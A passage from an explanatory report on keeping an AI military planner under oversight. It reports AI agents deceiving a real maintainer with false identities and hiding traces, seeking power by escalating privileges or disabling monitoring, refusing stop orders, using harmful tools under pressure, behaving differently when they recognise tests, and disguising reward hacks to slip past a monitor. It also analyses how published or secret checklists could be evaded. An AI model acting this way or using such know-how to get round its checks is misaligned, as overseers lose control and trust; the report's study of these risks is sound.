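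Colleagues who notice the problem may not mention it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the idea of an *authority gradient* from aviation. This is a gap in ability, experience or authority wide enough to keep junior people from voicing concerns. A lieutenant who disagrees with both a colonel and the command's most accurate planner faces a gap in rank and in apparent ability.

### An attempt to pressure a software maintainer

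In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a real person into approving something the agent could not approve itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, was running hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

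In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project unrelated to the test, then used false identities it had created to press the project's maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

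For the tests, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents had more freedom than they do in public use. Nobody had specifically told them not to manipulate people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The prompt does not fully explain the behavior, because the agent did the same in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

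In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reported on simulated reruns of the incident. They took the agent's summary of its own progress and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But with all 16 it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

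Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It cited, for example, a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though their evidence for that motive is indirect. A command therefore can't rely on asking its planner whether it would mislead an officer. Reading the planner's reasoning may not help either, if the planner has already excused the deception there.

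The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate is hard to interpret. Some of the improvement in the newer Anthropic models may also be due to their recognizing that they were being tested.

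The July incident shows that a model can deceive real people in pursuit of a task without anyone prompting it to, but it provides little evidence about whether any current model would patiently build influence. The agent's unsanctioned activity lasted at most four days, was aimed at getting through one challenge, and left conspicuous traces, including the unusual network traffic that alerted AISI. At the logistics command, the closest equivalent would be a planner that misled a fuel officer to get one convoy out on time. A strategic planner that spent a year helping a friendly officer's career would have to behave very differently.

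### Whom AI models help to gain power

An officer could also start the alliance by asking an AI system for help with their own ambitions. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tests how 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese, respond to such requests. In one request, a researcher with a new doctorate wants to become the sole official in charge of an archive's licensing terms, which its contributors currently decide by vote. None of the requests specifies a method, so a model that refuses cannot be objecting to the method.

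| What the user asks for | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To reduce someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something sensitive that shifts no power | 20.3% |

The models therefore gave at least some help with about three-quarters of the requests to take power from someone else. They refused 13.8 percent of these requests when an individual would lose power and 41.3 percent when a whole society would. An officer who wanted help taking over a colleague's remit would be making the kind of request that models refuse least. General caution may explain many of the refusals, since the models refused sensitive requests that shifted no power almost as often. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1 to 35 percent across models.

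When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request but rose by a factor of only 1.43 for the others. Martorell and colleagues note that this could give AI agents an incentive to pose as humans. A planner with an officer as an ally would not need to pose as one, because the officer could make the request. A command that uses a second AI system to screen proposals should therefore record whether an idea came from the planner, even when an officer submits it.

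PowerBench tests only a model's first answer to an invented request, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, turning it on lowered refusal rates on average. The benchmark measures how readily models help with other people's ambitions, not whether the models seek influence themselves.

### Tracing an officer's gains to the planner

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by looking at who benefits from decisions, how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and whom people in the organisation try to please. They caution that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. So if officers rarely overrule the AI planner, they may be deferring to it, or it may be proposing only plans they would accept.

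A command could separate these explanations by having officers write down their own choice before they see the planner's. If their first choice matches the recommendation in 60 of 100 decisions and their final choice matches it in 90, they gave way in 30 of the 40 cases where they had disagreed, which puts Oberman's influence coefficient at 75 percent. Giving way that often could be good if the planner was usually right, so the command should also compare how the choices turned out. A planner that proposed only what officers already wanted would produce few disagreements.

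Reviewers would also need a record of each change in an officer's responsibilities, budget or post, which plan proposed it, and how often the officer had followed the planner before. Officers who take good advice tend to get good results and may deserve promotion, so reviewers would need to compare officers with similar results. If the planner chose at random between two equally successful officers, it would propose extra work for the more compliant one three times in a row with a probability of 1 in 8, and eight times in a row with a probability of 1 in 256.

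Even then, the planner might only be minimising delay, as in the earlier example of fuel requests, since officers who rarely object also approve plans quickly. The command would still have reason to reverse a pattern that would move decisions away from the officers most likely to notice a bad plan.

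## Whether to publish the list, withhold it or vary it

A planner that knows how reviewers trace officers' promotions back to its advice has a reason to seek influence by another route. The command must therefore decide how much to reveal about its checks. It could publish the whole list, so that critics can find gaps and aligned planners can avoid needless flags. It could withhold the list, so that a strategic planner doesn't know which routes to influence are safe. Or it could publish the list but vary which flags reviewers investigate, so that a planner can't predict the next check.

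The choice matters most for the checks that take the most work. Reviewers can check every plan against the six questions in minutes, but they can't hold a timed exercise without the planner every week, or trace who gained from every decision made in a year.

### Speeding drivers and secret patrols

*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) models the same choice for police who can patrol only part of a road network. The network has Z miles of road, and each of G officers covers one mile. A driver gains V from speeding on a mile and pays a fine K if caught. If the police keep their locations secret, the expected fine for speeding is KG/Z per mile, so the driver speeds everywhere if that is less than V and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce their locations and K is more than V, drivers slow down on the patrolled miles and speed on the rest.

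Suppose a strategic planner at the logistics command could seek influence by 100 routes, and reviewers can check 20 of them. The penalty for getting caught is ten times what the planner would gain from a route. If the checks are secret, the expected penalty on each route is 0.2 × 10, or twice the gain, so the planner does best to avoid all 100. Announcing the checks would protect only the 20 routes being checked. But if reviewers can check only 5 routes, the expected penalty under secrecy is 0.05 × 10, or half the gain, so secret checks would not deter the planner from any route, while announcing them would protect those 5. Secrecy is the better policy when reviewers can check more than 10 routes.

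Lazear also considers announcing which roads the police will patrol without saying exactly where on them. For the Fourth of July weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. Reviewers with 5 checks could likewise name 49 routes and check 5 of them at random. If the penalty is 10 times the gain, the expected penalty on each route would be 5/49 × 10, or 1.02 times the gain, which is just enough to deter the planner from using any of the 49.

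| Checks available | Routes protected by secret checks | By announcing the exact checks | By announcing a pool and drawing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 49 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 19 |

These figures assume that the planner knows how many checks there are but not which ones. If reviewers kept using the same 20 secret checks, the planner might work out what they were, perhaps from reviewers' questions about its plans. It could then use any of the other 80 routes, and secrecy would protect no more than publication. Drawing new checks for each plan avoids this because there is no fixed selection to learn.

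Deterrence also requires a penalty that matters to the planner. If the penalty were only twice the gain, reviewers would need more than 50 secret checks to deter it. A planner that expected the command to replace it soon anyway would have even less to lose, and if the penalty were smaller than the gain, announced checks wouldn't deter it either. Reviewers could still remove whatever they caught from the plan, so 20 checks would block about 20 routes whether they were announced or secret, but only secret checks would catch the planner trying to use one.

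Lazear finds a similar conflict in tax collection. When auditors are few, announcing which deductions they will examine prevents more cheating, but secrecy raises more money because some cheats pay fines. A command would gain evidence instead of fines. If a planner used 10 of the 100 routes and reviewers secretly checked 5 at random, they would have a 42 percent chance of catching it at least once. If they announced the five, the planner would avoid those routes and the reviewers would learn nothing. A command that most wants to know whether its planner is misaligned may therefore prefer secret checks, even when there are too few to deter it.

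### When secrecy makes a rule less accurate

In Hardt's game, the school published its rule and families adapted to it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a bank that designs a rule to withstand this kind of gaming but then keeps it secret. Loan applicants have to guess the rule from past decisions, such as those on their friends' loans. The *price of opacity* is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess minus its error rate when they know the rule:

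err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the bank's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess. If the price is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

A small error in the guess can matter a lot, because applicants change their figures only as much as they think they need to. Many end up close to the line, and a slightly wrong guess leaves them on the wrong side of it. Ghalme and colleagues prove that withholding the rule raises its error rate whenever the share of applicants whose outcome changes is more than twice the error rate under publication. They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Withholding the rule raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096.

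The proofs also contain an argument for secrecy. Whenever secrecy changes an applicant's outcome, the bank rejects someone it would have accepted under a public rule. Some of these applicants are creditworthy and some are not. A secret checklist would therefore have both a higher hit rate and a higher false-alarm rate. Ghalme and colleagues count both kinds of mistake equally, but a command might think that missing a strategic planner was much worse than querying an aligned one. Secrecy would still cause more false alarms. For example, an aligned planner might request ten days of access when seven would do, only because it didn't know that reviewers query anything over a week.

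Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider a decision-maker who judges applicants one at a time and improves the rule along the way. Applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past rules. The weights depend on a number γ between 0 and 1, which is higher the longer applicants remember old rules. In some cases, hiding the rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In others, hiding it multiplies the worst case by the largest number of different kinds of applicant who can make themselves look the same.

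This is partly because applicants who can see that nothing they do will get them accepted leave their features alone, so the decision-maker sees their true features. Applicants who are guessing may make pointless changes that hide them. These results are for the worst case and assume that the decision-maker learns the truth after every decision. A command rarely finds out whether a planner was misaligned, so it would struggle to improve its list under either policy. Podimata also notes that researchers have not settled on a standard model of people who know only part of a rule.

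### How people adapted in Kenya and Chile

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested how publishing a rule affected the behaviour of 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use, as some digital lenders do to set credit limits. In some weeks the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones like a particular group, such as high earners. Some participants knew only about the prize, while others saw how much each extra call or text would earn them. High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. On average, participants who had to guess the rule did the opposite, while those who saw it moved towards the high earners' pattern, although both responses varied widely.

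Revealing a standard rule raised its average error by 23 percent. The researchers had also paid people to change single habits to measure how hard each was to change. They used the results to build a second rule that relied less on easily changed habits, such as texting. When this second rule was public, its error was only about 8 percent higher than the standard rule's when secret. These percentages may not apply to better rules, because phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income. But the result supports the earlier advice to choose flags for behavior that a planner would find hard to give up, since publishing them reduces accuracy less.

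A command can't pay a planner to reveal how hard each flag is to avoid, but it could ask its staff to estimate this. A similar approach worked fairly well for a study in Kenya. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how the study's participants would respond. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty, though they underestimated how hard the habits were to change. Staff would probably be worse at judging what is easy for an AI system.

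Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while the fish breed. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) tested whether keeping the timing of inspections secret helps to enforce this public rule. The national fisheries service randomly varied its inspections across 106 groups of market vendors, and trained shoppers then tried to buy hake. A vendor caught selling it lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. Inspections on unpredictable days reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points relative to uninspected groups. Inspections on a regular timetable reduced it by 6 points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

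Vendors who were inspected on a timetable tended to sell on days and in markets that inspectors did not visit. Others hid the fish in coolers, or put fresh fish on ice and claimed that it was from August. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it. Sales fell by 16 points where inspectors came once a week and by only 7 where they came twice. That difference could be chance, but it fits the researchers' theory that vendors learn from each visit what inspectors overlook. A planner that submits hundreds of plans would have many more chances to learn.

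Chile also tried telling customers about the ban. This reduced open sales of hake by 13 points, and vendors in areas that had only the campaign did not hide or freeze any fish. Officers who know the flags could similarly refuse or report favours from the planner, but not if the command keeps the list from them.

### Keeping random checks random

The theory of randomised rules also supports unpredictable checks. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, judge a rule by both its accuracy and the effort that qualified applicants waste on gaming it. They prove that the best balance of the two requires a rule that accepts some applicants by chance. But the institution has no reason to stick to such a rule, because once applicants have responded, it can do better by switching to a fixed cutoff.

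Reviewers would face a similar temptation to skip a two-day check when the lottery assigns it to a plan that looks harmless. An office outside the review chain could draw the checks and record whether reviewers carried them out. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) warns that existing regulations may limit random rules in some areas. Such limits should be less of an obstacle for a command, because chance would determine only how closely reviewers examined a plan, not whether they approved it.

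### Lists in the training data

A planner may have read a public list in training, in which case it would not have to infer the list from its reviewers' behaviour. Developers could remove such material from the training data. A misaligned system can deceive its overseers reliably only if it knows a good deal about them, including what behaviour they want and how they look for misalignment, and it could not work most of this out from unrelated text. Much of the writing on the subject is on a few forums and research sites, so developers might be able to remove it without making the model much less capable. Some would get through, but a planner with gaps in its knowledge would be more likely to reveal its deception by mistake.

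The main objection to filtering is that a model that has never read about misalignment would be worse at helping with safety research and advising policymakers about AI risks, and people want AI systems to do both. Developers could partly solve this by testing the filtered model first and, if it seems safe, teaching a copy the missing material. They could still keep the exact test procedures from every model.

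Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a related idea, that training on text about misaligned AI makes models more likely to behave that way. They trained versions of a fairly small model from scratch on different data, then gave each version questions with an aligned and a misaligned option. For two of the versions, they added millions of invented documents about AI systems in situations like those in the questions, making up about 1 percent of the data. Some of the questions had no matching documents.

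| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus examples of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus examples of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues conclude that adding examples of aligned AI to the training data works much better than removing examples of misaligned AI, and it doesn't require filtering. The benefit lasted through the later training that developers use to make models helpful and safe. After that training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time and the model trained on aligned examples did so 9 percent of the time. The model trained on extra examples of misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one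 after the later training, so such examples don't always make a model worse.

The questions spelled out both options, so they measured which one a model would pick, not whether it could recognise a checklist and plan around it. Examples of good behaviour might even teach a strategic planner what reviewers hope to see. If the result carries over, a command that publishes its list could add one to each flag, such as a planner that asks for limited access and gives it up when the job is done.

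Filtering training data can keep specific knowledge out of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes models that did not acquire hazardous biological knowledge after researchers filtered it from their training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports success removing individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, and finds that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. But it also calls the method a blunt instrument that removes knowledge somewhat imprecisely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experiments of this kind can be expensive and error-prone, and that their results come slowly.

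Flags would probably be harder to keep from a model by filtering its training data than biology would, because a model that knows how armies work could guess that reviewers would object to a plan giving it control of the fuel database. It would be much less likely to guess the details of a planted test case. Filtering also wouldn't stop a planner that can search the internet or the command's own files from finding the list once it is in service.

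### What secrecy costs

Bank regulators have long had a similar argument. The US Federal Reserve runs annual stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* explains that under the older arrangement, banks knew which date's balance sheet the Fed would test. The Fed published the recession scenario only after the banks could no longer change their positions, and it did not disclose its models. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes the former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo's argument that full disclosure would let banks take risks in areas the test measured badly. It also describes a later compromise, in which the Fed released some equations and showed how its models treated hypothetical loans, but still withheld the full models.

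In October 2025 the Fed proposed much fuller disclosure, under which it would publish each model's equations, variables and coefficients and invite public comment every year, according to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025). Barr (2025), a member of the Fed's board, objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would game the test and that it could become an "ossified exercise" giving false comfort. Barr (2026) argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that this was already happening, because the board was proposing to freeze part of banks' capital requirements at outdated levels. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board approved the reforms by six votes to one in September 2026.

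Barr's complaint about stagnation applies here too. If every new flag had to go through public consultation, the developer might release several new models before reviewers could use it. But the case for openness is also strong. Guynn, in *Dynamism and transparency in stress testing*, replies that much of what regulators call gaming is indistinguishable from compliance, like driving at 74.9 where the limit is 75. Similarly, a planner that keeps its access requests just under a published threshold is complying with it, and if reviewers are uneasy about the result, they have set the threshold too high.

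Secrecy can also discourage useful behaviour. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) presents a model in which banks that can't see the regulator's test avoid some investments that would benefit society, because they fear failing. The regulator could correct this by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be better. At the logistics command, if developers had trained an aligned planner to avoid flags it couldn't predict, it might stop asking for access it needed, and units could run short of fuel.

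A command that keeps its list secret would also lose outside criticism. Anyone can point out that the Institute for Security and Technology's list depends on the word "unauthorized", because the list is public. If a secret list had mistakes, few people besides its authors could find them. Commands also can't compare hit rates or false-alarm rates unless they share their flags.

Full secrecy is not always lawful. Where the law requires a developer to publish its safety framework, the developer has to disclose at least the broad outline of its checks, which a planner can then read. The framework can still describe the kinds of test the developer runs without including every test case.

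### Publishing the categories and withholding the tests

A command can therefore treat different parts of its list differently.

| Part of the list | Policy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The six questions and the categories of flag | Publish | A capable planner could guess them anyway, and officers and critics need them |
| Thresholds, such as a week of access | Publish, with a margin | Secret thresholds cause false alarms for aligned planners |
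| Which expensive checks reviewers will run | Draw at random for each plan | The planner can't learn a fixed pattern |
| Planted test cases | Withhold, then publish after retiring them | They lose their value once a planner has seen them |

Chile's results support combining a public rule with unpredictable inspections, and Lazear's model shows how this could let a few checks protect a larger number of routes. With 5 checks and a penalty ten times the gain, reviewers can protect at most 49 routes, so a command that announced a pool of 100 would protect none of them. It would do better to name the routes that worry it most and admit that it can't cover the rest.

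The secret test cases need some outside scrutiny, since the command could otherwise use secrecy to hide weak ones. It could let an independent evaluator examine them and publish how often reviewers caught the planted problems. It would also need a steady supply of new cases. If each use of a case had a 5 percent chance of revealing it to the planner or its developer, the case would have only about a 60 percent chance of still being secret after ten uses. A secret case also has to look like ordinary work, because a strategic planner that recognised it as a test would behave well.

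## What tests of current AI systems show

To evade a published checklist, a strategic planner would need an inclination to seek power, the ability to recognise a planted test and a way to use its knowledge of a check to get past it. Researchers have tested current AI models for each of these separately. They used general-purpose models, mostly on computer tasks, so the results apply to a military planner only indirectly.

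### Power-seeking in the open

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer. Each model worked through ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. A model could do each task without extra powers, although they might look useful. The paper defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. For example, one task was to create an account for an auditor who could read the system's logs but change nothing. If a model created the account and also gave itself unrestricted administrator rights, that counted as power-seeking.

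The paper's five categories are close to the logistics command's six questions.

| Category | Example | Closest question on the command's list | Average score before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Starting copies of itself on other servers | Is the planner harder to replace? | 0.34% |
| Increasing autonomy | Moving from restricted user to administrator | Does it get new permissions? | 0.27% |
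| Resource acquisition | Taking computing time from other processes | Does it get more resources? | 0.87% |
| Environment modification | Switching off security monitoring as an "optimization" | Does the plan weaken review? | 2.38% |
| Strategic concealment | Deleting the record of its commands | Does the plan hide anything? | 0.25% |

Azarm and colleagues ran the tasks with each model under four conditions. The models read either that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests, that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both warnings, or neither. Ten runs for each model and condition gave 2,800 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also one of the seven models tested, acted as judge and flagged 51 of the tasks, or 1.8 percent. Two human annotators read all 51 and agreed with the judge on 40.

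After correction for the judge's false alarms, the rates ranged from 0 percent for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other five models were all below 1.6 percent. Gemini's rate probably overstates how often it sought power, because it often read the names of later tasks in the queue, invented instructions for them and started work. The threat of termination made no clear difference. The average rate before correction was 1.0 percent with that threat alone and 2.0 percent with no warning, but each condition had too few runs to draw much from the gap.

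Task difficulty mattered more. When models needed 16 to 20 turns for a task, they sought power in 8.7 percent of cases, compared with 1.0 percent when they finished within five. This pattern was significant in only some models, and Gemini's inventions may explain part of it. If it holds for planning, reviewers should look most closely at the plans the planner had difficulty producing.

The low power-seeking rates also exclude refusals to stop, which Azarm and colleagues scored separately and which would worry a commander. In some runs, the researchers sent the model a security alert with the correct verification code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. Opus reasoned that an attacker had stolen the code, which is a sensible suspicion in computer security, and the researchers could send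 the alert only as an ordinary user message. Commanders would need a stop order that works whether or not the planner believes it is genuine.

### What the perfect detection rate covers

To check that their judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues also told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and persist when told to stop. The judge, running on the same model, flagged all 40 of these runs. The tested model was even easier to catch than a naive misaligned planner, because it had orders to seek power and no reason to hide it.

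A strategic planner would prefer actions that looked necessary for the task, and the judge counts only what goes beyond the task. The correction for the judge's errors shows how much depends on this. If *p* is the share of tasks the judge flags, *q₀* the share of harmless tasks it correctly leaves alone and *q₁* its hit rate, the estimated true rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here *p* is 1.82 percent and *q₀* is 99.6 percent. If the hit rate is 100 percent, the true rate across all models is 1.4 percent. If the hit rate were only 20 percent because models disguised most of what they did, the true rate would be 7.3 percent with the same 51 flags.

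To check for missed cases, the researchers read a random sample of 51 unflagged tasks and then some more. They found no power-seeking and assumed that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were harmless. The check is good evidence that the judge missed little that a careful person would notice. But power-seeking disguised well enough to fool the judge might also fool the annotators, so reading more transcripts would not settle the question. A better control would use a model that has a reason to hide its aim, where the researchers already know what that aim is.

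### Harmful shortcuts under pressure

Models behave much worse when the permitted way to do a task fails. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a task and two tools, either of which could supposedly complete it. One tool was safe and the other was harmful, and the instructions described the harmful tool's consequences and warned against using it. Every correct call to the safe tool returned an error attributed to the system behind it, so the model could either use the harmful tool or leave the task unfinished.

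The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying or spreading itself). Sehwag and colleagues ran each scenario under six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks: time, money, scarce resources, self-preservation, the prospect of more power, and evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for choosing harmful tools reached 79.0 percent under pressure. OpenAI's o3 scored lowest of the models the researchers highlight, but its score also rose significantly as pressure increased.

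Tool names also had a large effect. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8 percent when the harmful tools' names made the harm obvious and 59.3 percent when the names sounded harmless, although the descriptions and warnings stayed the same. Models could often state the safety policy they then broke. Reviewers should therefore check what each requested permission allows, since a planner may treat a dangerous one as routine if it has a harmless-sounding name.

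The same Gemini model scored 5.56 percent in *SysAdmin* and 79.0 percent in *PropensityBench*, mostly because a model could succeed without extra powers in the first test but only by doing harm in the second. How often a planner would overreach at a real command depends on how often the permitted route is blocked, so neither figure predicts it. *PropensityBench* also measures willingness to break rules to finish a job, not a lasting interest in influence.

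Most of these models are now old, and newer ones do better on some similar tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results on more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, that the company had deliberately weakened. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in the AISI incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has also looked for sabotage of safety research by four models working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues,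 reports no confirmed case.

Mythos 5.2 may simply be better behaved. But its outputs, and those of the related model Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Noticing a test

OpenAI said in December that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The strongest models detect inconsistent responses from simulated tools, invented data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so a test that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly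 the American level within a few months.

In an OpenAI study of six models, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae, the models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. The comparison with real use is needed because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would notice every test without being able to tell tests from real work. These models could tell the difference reasonably well, but they also mistook a fair amount of real work for a test.

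A model's written reasoning reveals only some of the cases in which it recognizes an evaluation. For one set of case studies, Anthropic picked transcripts in which the model never mentioned an evaluation, and it warns that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Catching a model while it misbehaves may also be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

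### Behaving differently because of it

Noticing a test is harmless if the model then does what it would have done anyway. Under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, the model may say that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real.

Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings. All six did so less often in the test than in real use, the opposite of the change people usually fear. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. What the model thought the test was for seems to explain much of the gap. Models respected the warning 61.3 percent of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they took the warning for one of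 those instructions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) concludes that evaluation awareness can make a test either overstate or understate how often a model will misbehave.

Fable 5.2 cheated less in a small experiment when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Because the experiment changed only what the models were told, it measures an effect on behaviour, which a count of remarks that suggest a model suspects a test does not. It was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. On another task, which had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap, Fable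 5.2 still cheated.

Anthropic has examined its models' internal activity to measure how often test awareness affects their choices. In 43 percent of automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Reviewers need that information. For example, a transcript in which the model double-checked its arithmetic because it suspected a test would count towards the 43 percent.

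Anthropic did estimate the effect of evaluation awareness on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The company's April 2026 risk update describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated and repeated the audits. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is the most direct published evidence that a model was not hiding an interest in power during tests, although Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would expose such an interest. Anthropic relied more on records of real internal use, and judged the overall risk from evaluation awareness to be low.

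Anthropic seems to have become less confident since then. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In March, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint piece by the evaluator Apollo Research and OpenAI, had already stated that such awareness had influenced the results of alignment tests.

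How much a planner's ability to recognise tests matters to a command that plants test cases depends on how often the planner misbehaves when it thinks a plan is real. Suppose it recognises 95 percent of planted cases and misbehaves in all the others. Fifty independent cases would then expose it with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If it misbehaved in only 1 in 20 of the plans it took for real, the probability would drop to about 12 percent. Over 1,000 real plans, it would still misbehave about 50 times, or somewhat less often if it sometimes mistook real work for a test.

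### Whether knowing a check helps to defeat it

Anthropic's April update also reports tests of one of the company's automated monitors, which looks for *reward hacks* during training. These are ways AI models sometimes find to score well without doing the task as intended. The monitor detected about 90 percent of a set of realistic hacks often enough to raise a serious alarm. Researchers also asked Mythos Preview to disguise hacks that the monitor reliably caught. None fell below the alarm threshold when the model had a single attempt, but about 40 percent did when it could try repeatedly with feedback.

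If those proportions held for the whole set, the monitor's hit rate would fall from about 90 to about 54 percent. Anthropic calls the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against this monitor, so they wouldn't get such feedback. The researchers also asked for the disguises, so the result is evidence that models can produce them, but not that they are inclined to.

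A planner at the logistics command would also get some feedback, since it would see which plans the reviewers sent back and perhaps why. It would get far less feedback than the model in the experiment did, but would keep getting it for months. Reviewers can easily record every version of a plan. They can then see whether a request disappeared after an objection or came back in different words, and judge the final version against the first. The experiment also suggests that general knowledge of a check helps a planner less than practice against it. Anthropic reports that most of its agents get no information about what monitoring is in place and are generally bad at guessing.

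### How developers keep a check honest

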